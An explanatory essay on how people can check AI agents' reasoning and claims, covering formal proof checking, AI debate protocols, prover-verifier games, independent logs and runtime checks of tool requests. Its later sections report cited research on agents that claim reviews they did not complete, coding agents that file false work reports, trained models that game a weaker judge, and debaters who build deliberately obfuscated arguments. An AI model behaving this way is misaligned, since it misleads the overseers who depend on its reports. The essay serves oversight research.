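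Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three withdrawn manuscripts did not. Three manuscripts with one shared error are too few to compare error rates, but a wrong sign is the kind of error that Lean's kernel catches, because the false step has no proof.

Some manuscripts came with Lean code that did not cover their main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who knew only that the manuscript came with checked code could easily conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

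OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning alongside the manuscripts, according to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For most of the results, readers therefore have no account of how the model found the proof. This matters to anyone studying the model, but it doesn't weaken the proofs.

### Why a decision needs more than a valid argument

A mathematician can use a theorem without ever relying on its author again. But the manager who approves an order for valves will probably let the same agent place the next one, so the manager has a reason to care how the agent chose.

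Even for a single order, showing that the argument is valid establishes less than it does in mathematics, where a theorem rests on definitions and axioms that mathematicians already accept. Claim 5, that B should be chosen under the purchasing rules, rests on prices, a certificate and a delivery date, and the agent may have got any of these wrong. The goal is also open to question, because the purchasing rules may leave out something the company wants, such as a second supplier in case the first one fails.

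Omissions also matter more in reasons for a decision than in a proof. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when more are added, a property logicians call monotonicity. Reasons for a decision lack this property, since a new fact can undermine them. If B turned out to be close to bankruptcy, the derivation from the purchasing rules would still be valid, but B would be a bad choice. The manager therefore needs to know what the agent left out, and checking the steps it wrote down will not reveal that.

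### Translating ordinary reasoning into logic

Agents mostly write their reasons in ordinary language, so a program can check the logic only after something has translated it. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, present a system that does this for each step of a trace in turn:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. If repeated attempts fail, the verdict is "untranslatable".
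2. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, compares the new formula with those already established. If they rule it out, the verdict is "contradiction". If they imply it, the step passes.
3. If they do neither, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source documents or common sense. The solver tests whether the premise fits with the established formulas and is enough to imply the step. If not, the verdict is "ungrounded".
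4. Optionally, another call to a language model judges whether the source really contains the premise or, for common sense, whether the premise is acceptable.

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and a document grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. One step in the trace is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing established so far implies this, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The next step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The solver derives this from the document's under-21 rule, and it follows that Charlie qualifies.

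The same procedure would help with claim 5, where the note leaves out the premise that B's certificate is valid. The solver would need that premise and the premise that B can deliver on time. It would need nothing about A's certificate, since B has the lower bid whether or not A is eligible. The model could find the first premise in B's certificate, but for the second it might find only a promise of prompt delivery in B's sales brochure. A judge that checks whether the premise appears in a source would accept the brochure, so claim 5 would pass even with no other evidence that B can deliver on time. The manager would still get a list of the premises on which the claim depends.

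Feng and colleagues tested the system on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column of the table follows from their other figures.

| Type of question | Traces that pass | Correct answers when the trace passes | Correct answers when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

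For the logic puzzles, the verdict predicts well whether the answer is correct. For the other two, a failure is very weak evidence of a wrong answer, since about four in five failing traces still end in a correct one. The most common failure was an ungrounded step. Feng and colleagues attribute this to traces that assume too much, but the verdict would be the same if a language model overlooked a premise in the source.

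A trace passes only if the model can translate every step, so the pass rates are also lower bounds on the share of traces that are fully translatable. When the researchers showed the model the verdicts and asked it to revise its traces, contradictions and ungrounded steps became rarer, but translation failures stayed about as common.

Revision raised the pass rate for tax law from 15.2% to 25.2%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. For the logic puzzles, the pass rate rose by 15 points and the share of correct answers fell slightly. When a model rewrites a trace to satisfy a checker, the argument may improve, but the trace becomes a worse record of how the model first reached its answer. *LogicTrack* (2026) avoids this problem by checking each step while the model is still reasoning. The model writes its next step from the steps that have already passed, so the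 checked text is at least the text it was working from.

### The gap between a sentence and its formal version

A solver or kernel proves things about formulas, so someone still has to establish that the formulas mean what the sentences mean. Xena gives the example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

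*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that checking the translation still takes far less work than checking the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a person has to read one short statement instead of hundreds of pages. Other statements are much longer. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the theorem's formal statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry of Lean-verified results partly because readers who are not Lean experts find such checks hard.

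Ordinary language leaves more room for error. Feng and colleagues write that their system would report a contradiction if the trace contained the claim that Charlie was at most 15. But the formulas they print imply only that Charlie is at most 18, which is compatible with being at most 15. The solver would also need a lower bound, such as the fact that anyone born in 2005 turns at least 17 during 2022, which a human reader supplies without noticing.

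In the purchasing rules, "lowest bid" could mean the lowest price per valve or the lowest total including freight. Suppose A's quote includes delivery and B charges $6,000 for it. B is cheaper per valve, but its total is $47,000 and A's is $46,000. Both translations would run without error but recommend different suppliers. Even claim 2 could be mistranslated. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a careless translation could turn an extra cost into a saving of zero.

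Error messages do not reveal such mistakes, because the program still runs. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore reports separately how many translations run and how many of those lead to the correct answer. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), models translated material on logic into formal code. Letting them work as agents raised the share of code that compiled but not the share that was correct. Their success rate fell to nearly zero on the two most abstract chapters.

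*FaithformBench* (2026) uses Lean to test the translators. If a reasoning step is valid and Lean can refute its formal version, the translation must be wrong. This test catches only some errors, because a translator can also turn a valid step into a different true statement.

### When a person or another model judges the argument

If an argument has no formal version, a person or another model has to read it and judge it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They call a justification error-verifiable to the extent that it helps a reader tell whether the answer is correct.

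They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is correct and whether a reader judges it correctly without seeing the justification. For each group, they calculate how often readers who see the justification judge correctly, then average the four figures. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5 on this measure, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. They used 40 competition-level math problems, each with a model's answer. Every student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. The students were right in 83.6% of cases without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference is four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped either. The students could work out many of the problems themselves,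 as a manager can redo the sum in claim 2.

Justifications helped weaker readers. Three small language models that had to judge immediately were right in 55.0% of cases when they saw only the answer and in 84.8% when they also saw the justification. In this test, they did about as well without the justification (85.0%) when they could first write up to 256 tokens of their own reasoning. A manager who has never worked through the purchasing rules is closer to these weaker readers and has more to gain from the agent's explanation of claim 5, but is also less likely to notice the missing premise.

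The researchers next used language models as readers to compare answers on a larger scale. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower on error verifiability. This may be partly because strong models fail mainly on hard questions, where errors are harder for anyone to spot. Grouping answers by how readers judge them without a justification only roughly corrects for this.

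Comparing one model at different stages of training is more informative. Tulu 3.1, a small open model, learned first from example answers and then from preferences between pairs of answers. Zhu and colleagues examined the wrong answers to grade-school math problems that readers had accepted when they saw no justification. Readers who saw the justification caught 72% of these errors in the model's answers after the first stage, but only 60% after the second. The researchers suggest that preference training made the wrong justifications more fluent and removed cues that readers had relied on.

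Better presentation did not restore those cues. Simplifying the language lowered the scores of all three models tested on the grade-school problems, by 0.06 to 0.08. Rewording the least confident answers to sound uncertain helped little more than rewording all of them, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

Adding new information to the justification did help. For math, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten text included its verdicts, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. A neater purchasing note would therefore probably help the manager less than one in which an outside checker had marked B's certificate as "not confirmed".

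### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only to get correct answers to grade-school math problems could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained three roles against each other: a small verifier that predicted whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" prover that wrote correct solutions the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover that wrote incorrect solutions it would accept.

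During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the only verifier in training was a small model, but they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore trains one prover to write more clearly and another to deceive more skillfully, and a reader who has only the text may not know which one wrote it.

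Requiring one model to be both correct and checkable can reduce its accuracy, which researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by dividing the work. A solver learns only to be correct, and a translator turns its solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check. They prove that in equilibrium the translator's version is both checkable and faithful to the solver's solution, and their experiments showed no loss of accuracy. In practice, a receiver would have to trust that training came close to that equilibrium. Checking the translator's text can confirm that the argument is sound, but the translator writes it after the solver has reached its answer, so the check does not establish how the solver got there.

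## Judging a long argument when only some steps can be checked

Many arguments are too informal for a proof checker and too long for a person to read closely. A receiver can still check some of the steps, and the simplest method is to pick them at random. Suppose an agent's argument has 200 steps and the receiver has time to check 20. If exactly one step is false, the receiver has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to check 190 steps to have a 95% chance. If each step instead has an independent 10% chance of being false, checking 20 steps gives the receiver about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one false step.

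Random checks are therefore good at exposing an argument with many false steps but likely to miss a single one. Suppose the receiver initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be flawless or to contain exactly one false step. If 20 randomly chosen steps pass, the probability of a false step falls only from 50% to 47%.

When each step of an argument builds on the ones before it, one false step can invalidate the conclusion, as the sign error did in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts. Even if each of 200 steps is independently 99% likely to be right, the probability that all of them are right is only 13%. An argument that collects separate pieces of evidence depends less on any one of them. A buyer who prefers a supplier because of 200 good reviews has no reason to switch if one review proves to be fake. Checking 20 of those reviews at random and finding them all genuine would reassure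 the buyer a good deal, while finding 20 sound steps in a 200-step derivation is weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

### Proofs rewritten so that errors spread

A sender can make random checks far more likely to catch an error by rewriting the proof. For example, if two lists of 200 zeros and ones differ in one place, comparing them at a random place has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the difference. A much longer version of each list could have an entry for every possible selection of the 200 places, recording whether that selection contains an odd number of ones. The longer lists differ for every selection that includes the place where the originals differ, which is half of all selections, so one random comparison now has a 1 in 2 chance of revealing the difference.

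A computer can check a probabilistically checkable proof by reading a fixed number of bits at randomly chosen places, however long the proof is. Arora, Lund and colleagues showed in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems* that such proofs exist for every kind of statement whose ordinary proofs a computer can check quickly. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, anything offered as a proof fails each check with probability at least 1/2, so it would pass ten independent checks less than once in a thousand times.

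*Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, by Harsha and Sudan, gives a construction in which each check reads only 16 bits of the proof and rejects a false statement with a probability as close to 1/2 as one likes. However, the length of the new proof grows slightly faster than the cube of the original's length. Even exactly cubic growth would turn a 10,000-bit proof into one of a trillion bits.

This method needs a fully formal statement and an exact rule for what counts as a proof, because the rewriting turns any violation of that rule into errors throughout the text. No such rule exists for "B will deliver on time", or for most of the reasons people and agents give. Claim 5 in the purchasing note, that the rules favor B, could take this form if someone translated the rules into logic, but checking such a short argument in full would be quicker.

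### Two speakers with opposed interests

When statements are informal, a rival speaker can help the receiver find what to check. Lipman and Seppi (1995) found in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* that a receiver can reach correct conclusions with little proof if it knows that the speakers' preferences conflict. Whenever the receiver is about to draw a wrong conclusion, at least one speaker gains by correcting it.

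*Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023) describes two lawyers who know the true damages in a case, say $40,000. Lawyer 1 wants the judge to award a high amount, and lawyer 2 wants a low one. Only lawyer 2 has evidence, and it can rule out just one incorrect figure, which lawyer 2 chooses. Lawyer 1 names a figure first. Lawyer 2 then presents the evidence and names another figure. If the evidence rules out lawyer 1's figure, the judge accepts lawyer 2's. Otherwise, the judge accepts lawyer 1's.

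If lawyer 1 claims $60,000, lawyer 2 can disprove that figure, claim zero and win, but lawyer 2 cannot disprove a claim of $40,000. Lawyer 1 therefore does best by telling the truth, and the judge awards the right amount without knowing the range of possible amounts. The lawyers have to speak in turn so that lawyer 2 hears the claim before choosing which figure to disprove.

Glazer and Rubinstein's receiver, who faced a single sender and could check one of two facts, still made errors in a sixth of cases. Here, one piece of evidence removes all errors, but only because lawyer 2 knows the truth and can disprove any false figure. Much of the research on debate between AI systems covers cases where the rival lacks one or both of these advantages.

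### How a debate narrows to one claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game judged by a human. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each new fact reverses the judge's opinion. Debate can therefore handle reasons that further information would undermine, which checking the written steps cannot do. It also stays short because the two sides follow one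 line of objections and replies instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

A debate can also reduce how much of a long calculation a judge has to check. Suppose one system, the proposer, defends a 200-step calculation against a critic. The proposer states the final result and the intermediate result after step 100. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the critic points to that half. The proposer then states the result at the middle of that half, and the critic chooses again. After at most eight rounds, the judge has a single step to check. A judge who instead sampled 20 steps at random would find a single mistake only 10% of the time.

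*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a computer program could work. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function's steps, and the critic disputes one of them, a call to a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code.

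*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), is about how little a judge needs to read. In one of its protocols, the proposer writes out the value of every element of a logical circuit, and the critic names one element whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the element's number, its value and the values of its two inputs, a total of 23 bits for a circuit of about a million elements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem that efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge reads needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length.

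In theory, some such problems are far beyond the judge's own ability, such as working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly. But the theory assumes that the debaters also debate perfectly. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they acknowledge that only experiments can show where it is true.

### Flaws that neither side can find

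In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano soon reported a counterexample from experiments in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both sides know that the conclusion is wrong and that there must be a flaw, but neither knows where it is.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and after many rounds the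 judge checks a small range that almost certainly contains no factor.

In this example, the judge might notice that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes, and so distrust the argument. The physics arguments contained no such clue. To build such an argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong, argues that this claim establishes the answer, and then defends the claim the same way. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

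Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments as trees of claims, and each had about 30 claims before the map was half finished. On the claims at the ends of the branches, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side. A dishonest critic can always claim that such a long argument probably contains a mistake, and the judge has no way to tell whether the risk is high, as the critic says, or low, as the honest side says. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when checking random parts would also expose a bad argument, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn. This largely removes debate's advantage over random checks.

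### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their 2025 protocol so that the critic no longer has to find the mistake. It works in rounds:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the case for it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim, declares the estimator's probability for it too high, too low or about right, and splits it into smaller ones.
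4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the claim that remains.

The prover gains points and the estimator loses them when the prover correctly predicts the direction of an error. An error shows up when the estimator's probability for a claim does not fit the probabilities it later gives for the claim's parts, or when the final probability does not fit the human's judgment.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges. The estimator can call the main claim false and give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent, and the prover cannot improve on them without knowing where the factor is. The prover will probably choose an empty range, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split into ten, the error is about one point, so the prover gains almost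 nothing from the obfuscation.

An honest prover can succeed only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4.

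A chain of reasoning is far less stable. If exactly one step in a 200-step derivation is false, and each step is equally likely to be the false one, then each has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, yet the derivation certainly fails. Here ρ is 200. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds, so the protocol helps only where ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. When every subclaim must be true, the protocol has no advantage over picking subclaims at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

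The estimator can defeat an unstable argument even when its conclusion is true, so the protocol errs toward rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. This protection against bad arguments holds on average over many questions, so a single verdict may still be wrong. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Nobody could run the procedure that constructs it, because the procedure needs the correct answers, and whether training would find such an estimator is an open question. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the coauthors found and corrected the error.

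### What happens with real judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one of the statements, and the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

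The groups started ten points apart, so the difference between the two changes probably exaggerates the benefit. Guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is a modest result for anyone relying on the verdict. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

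*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it, and a weaker model judged it. In the debate version, a critic also stated whether it agreed and argued for its view. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, and most of the gain came from rejecting more of the incorrect ones.

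In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked answers much less often after receiving a critique, relying instead on the critic's word. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the lawyer example, in which the rival has to know something useful and be able to demonstrate it. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so a receiver could get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

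These experiments used debate to judge finished answers, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on math problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With the same model also acting as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

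In early runs without a word limit, the critic's responses grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models work together, rather than compete, to reduce their disagreement to simpler claims that the judge can verify. This improved the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average.

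### The winning argument and the actual reason

If the manager had two AI systems debate whether B should get the valve order, the critic would gain by pointing out that the note never states that B's certificate is valid, or that B charges extra for freight. A debate can reveal facts about the suppliers that the purchasing agent omitted and give the manager better grounds for accepting or rejecting claim 5. But it can't show whether the agent chose B for its price or because of the brochure, since the same arguments would win in either case.

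Even an honest debater may have to give the judge different reasons from the ones that led it to its answer. Barnes and Christiano point out that it may have relied on intuitions or shortcuts that the judge has no grounds to accept, and must then build another argument that the judge can follow. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both players reasoned in text that the judge could not see, and the judge decided only whether the final answer was correct. The rewards therefore did not discourage a proposer from finding the answer one way and justifying it another.

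The manager could instead have the systems debate claim 6, that the agent chose B because of the price, but the judge would still need something to check at the end. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the debate over claim 6, one system could argue that the brochure's praise for B swayed the agent, and the other that any sensible buyer would have taken the lower price. Without evidence from outside the debate, the manager would have to choose between two plausible stories.

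## Checking claims about facts and actions against independent records

Some of the outside evidence a debate needs already exists in records such as price quotes, server logs and bank statements. A record is independent if the agent did not write it and cannot alter it. Comparing an agent's claim with a record the agent controls tests only whether the agent is consistent.

Claim 1 in the purchasing note gives B's price as $4.10 and A's as $4.60. The manager should compare these figures with the suppliers' original quotes, for example in the company's mail archive. A spreadsheet of quotes that the agent compiled is weaker evidence, because a copying error in the spreadsheet would reappear in the note. If the figures match the original quotes, the manager has confirmed the claim without relying on the agent.

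Evidence for claim 3, that the agent looked up B's safety certificate at 14:02, should come from software the agent does not control. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's commands and tool requests in files the agent can read but not modify. After the session, a script compares these logs with the agent's own list of steps. The agent may have invented a listed step that has no log entry, or hidden a logged action that it did not list. The script also compares details. In one example, an agent reported a search in the region "Montreal", but its request had named "Ashburn".

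Comparing agents' claims with independent records often reveals false reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked the tool logs to see which files they had opened. A file counted as opened if the model had seen a single line that appeared only there. Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates for ordinary work may be lower.

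### Checking a request before it takes effect

A company can also make the comparison before an agent's action takes effect. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the agent attaches a form to each tool request instead of a free-form rationale. The form contains typed claims, which have a fixed format and a defined meaning. A program can therefore compare them with facts on the company's server, such as what the user asked for, the current policy and the tool's risk level.

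For a numerical limit, the program tests whether

amount requested ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount the user authorized.

Suppose the manager authorized up to $45,000 and the agent claims that its order will cost at most $42,000. An order for $41,000 passes, but one for $47,000 fails because it exceeds the claim. A claim of "at most $50,000" also fails, even if the order is for $41,000, because it exceeds what the manager authorized.

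The program returns one of three results:

- **Deny:** a claim contradicts a critical fact, such as the amount, the tool or the recipient.
- **Review:** there is no such contradiction, but a fact is missing, the agent reports high uncertainty or the action is high-risk. The server prepares a draft for a person to approve and must repeat the checks before carrying it out.
- **Allow:** every claim matches and the action is not high-risk.

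The server then applies the strictest of this result and the results of its ordinary permission and safety checks, so a good explanation cannot give an agent any authority it did not already have.

Only some parts of the form are enforceable in this way. The others are advisory, because the server has nothing to compare them with.

| What the agent states | What the server compares it with | Effect |
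|---|---|---|
| Operation, tool and recipient | The user's request, the approved tools and the action requested | A mismatch leads to denial |
| Limits on amounts | The action requested and the user's authorization | A violation leads to denial |
| Risk level | The server's own rating | Understating it leads to review |
| Untrusted sources in its input | The server's record of its input | Leaving one out leads to denial |
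| Its uncertainty | Nothing | High uncertainty leads to review; low uncertainty has no effect |
| Whether an untrusted source influenced it | Nothing | The server only records it |
| Free-text summary | Nothing | None |

If the server classed B's brochure as an untrusted source, the purchasing agent would have to list it. But the result would not depend on the agent's claim that the brochure did not influence it (claim 7), or on its claim that it chose B because of the price (claim 6), which would go in the free-text summary. The check can stop an order that the manager did not authorize, but it does not test the agent's reasons for placing the order.

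Zhu and Wang tested the program on 136 scenarios covering eight kinds of task, such as creating an expense or deleting a record. It gave the expected result in every scenario and allowed none of the 96 that contained a hard contradiction, meaning one that should lead to denial. A version that accepted any written justification allowed 60 of the 96, and a version that required a complete form but did not check the values allowed 55. However, Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios and derived the expected results from the rules that the program applies. The perfect score therefore shows that the program follows its rules, but does not measure how many errors those rules would catch in real work.

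Results with live models were weaker. Four models filled in the form for 12 invented tasks, and the result matched the expected one in 71 of 96 first attempts. All 25 misses came from two models. One wrote 17 forms that the program could not read, and the other's hosting service failed to respond eight times. After feedback, matches fell to 66 of 96. When the models had to repair forms with errors that the researchers had added, 19 of 32 attempts matched. The program still allowed none of the 64 requests that it should have denied.

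A pass is also reliable only if the server's facts are correct. If the software that recorded the manager's instruction had stored $450,000 instead of $45,000, an order for ten times too many valves could pass.

### Checking a finished run

A form covers one action, whereas an agent's final report may summarize hundreds. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks a finished run. Language models choose and carry out the checks, but an ordinary program computes the verdict from the results.

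1. A model splits the agent's account into claims and notes which claims depend on which others. The program ties each claim about a past action to the logged tool call.
2. Another model lists obligations for each claim, which are conditions that must hold if the claim is true. It derives the obligations for the final result from the task description alone, without seeing the agent's account, so the agent cannot lower the standard. A critic then looks for conditions that are missing or too strict.
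3. Other models propose a check for each obligation, run it and review the evidence.
4. The program combines the results into a certificate, which also lists the obligations that remain unresolved because a check failed to run or was impossible.

The system distinguishes two kinds of evidence. "Record" evidence comes from the log of the agent's tool calls, and "world" evidence comes from inspecting what the agent delivered. If only record evidence supports the final result, the verdict is "unverified".

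In the valve case, the obligations for the final result would come from the purchasing rules: B made the lowest eligible bid, its certificate is valid, and it can deliver by the date needed. The list would include the certificate's validity even though the agent never stated it in its note. Confirming it would take a check beyond the log entry at 14:02, such as a query to the body that issued the certificate. Nobody can check the delivery yet. If everything else held, the verdict would be "partial", with delivery listed as unresolved.

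Sun and colleagues tested the system on five recorded runs of each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each task, the system had to pick a run that had passed the benchmark's own tests. The choice made no difference for 53 tasks, because either all five runs had passed or none had. For the other 36, the system ranked a passing run first 30 times, while the same language model succeeded 24 times when it only read and scored the transcripts. Over all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 and 74. A tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs had passed, so a user who had to pick a single run might do somewhat worse.

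The system also caught an error that the benchmark had missed. One agent's fast program for a matrix calculation passed the benchmark's tests, but the checker tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the program's answer violated a condition stated in the task. Anyone can run the program on that input and confirm the failure, which is not possible with a score alone.

In two of the six misses, the system verified a failing run because its evidence depended on the agent's own output. In one, the agent had repaired a damaged database, and the system checked the agent's answer against the repaired version. A stronger model in the same roles made the same mistake on that run. In two other cases, the system rejected the only passing run because it read the task too literally, and in the last two it could not run the decisive checks. Certifying a run also took tens of minutes, while the agent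 took about three to produce it.

### Certifying claims from partial data

A checker may have only part of the relevant record. In an example from *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), someone asks how many accounts were reachable from a particular account during March. The database returns the first 100 accounts and an exact total of 343.

Zhang counts a claim as certified if it is true of every complete result that fits the delivered rows and the reported facts. "There are 343 accounts" is certified, and "there are 100 accounts" is refuted. Suppose the agent counts 12 accounts on the page that meet some further condition. Any number of the 243 undelivered accounts might also meet it, so the certified answer is the interval from 12 to 255. Even if no account on the page met the condition, the agent could not claim that none of the 343 did.

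The same reasoning applies to prices. If a database held five bids for the valves and returned only those from A and B, the agent could establish that B's bid was lower than A's, but not that it was the lowest of the five, because any of the other three might be lower. This method relies on the database to report what it left out. Without the total of 343, even a more capable model could certify only that there were at least 100 accounts.

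A certified answer can also go out of date. In Zhang's example, someone corrects an error in the March data after the agent has saved its answer. If the system recorded which data the answer depended on, it can mark the answer "possibly stale" before anyone uses it again.

Zhang lists nine obligations that an agent's answers and actions may carry, and argues that no data system can meet one of them, intent fidelity, which requires the query to represent what the user meant. For example, "during March" might refer to when the accounts were connected or to when someone recorded the connection. The database can answer either question correctly, but that doesn't show which the user meant. Zhang suggests running the plausible versions and asking the user only if the results differ. If including freight changes which supplier has the lowest bid, the purchasing agent should ask the manager whether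 to include it.

### True records that do not support the claim

A record can be accurate but concern something other than what the agent claimed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work in 37% of them. The agents had often done real work. One agent reported that a fix was "already on" a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program). It had uploaded the fix, but someone had merged the pull request into the program more than an hour before the agent created the fix. Another agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old version.

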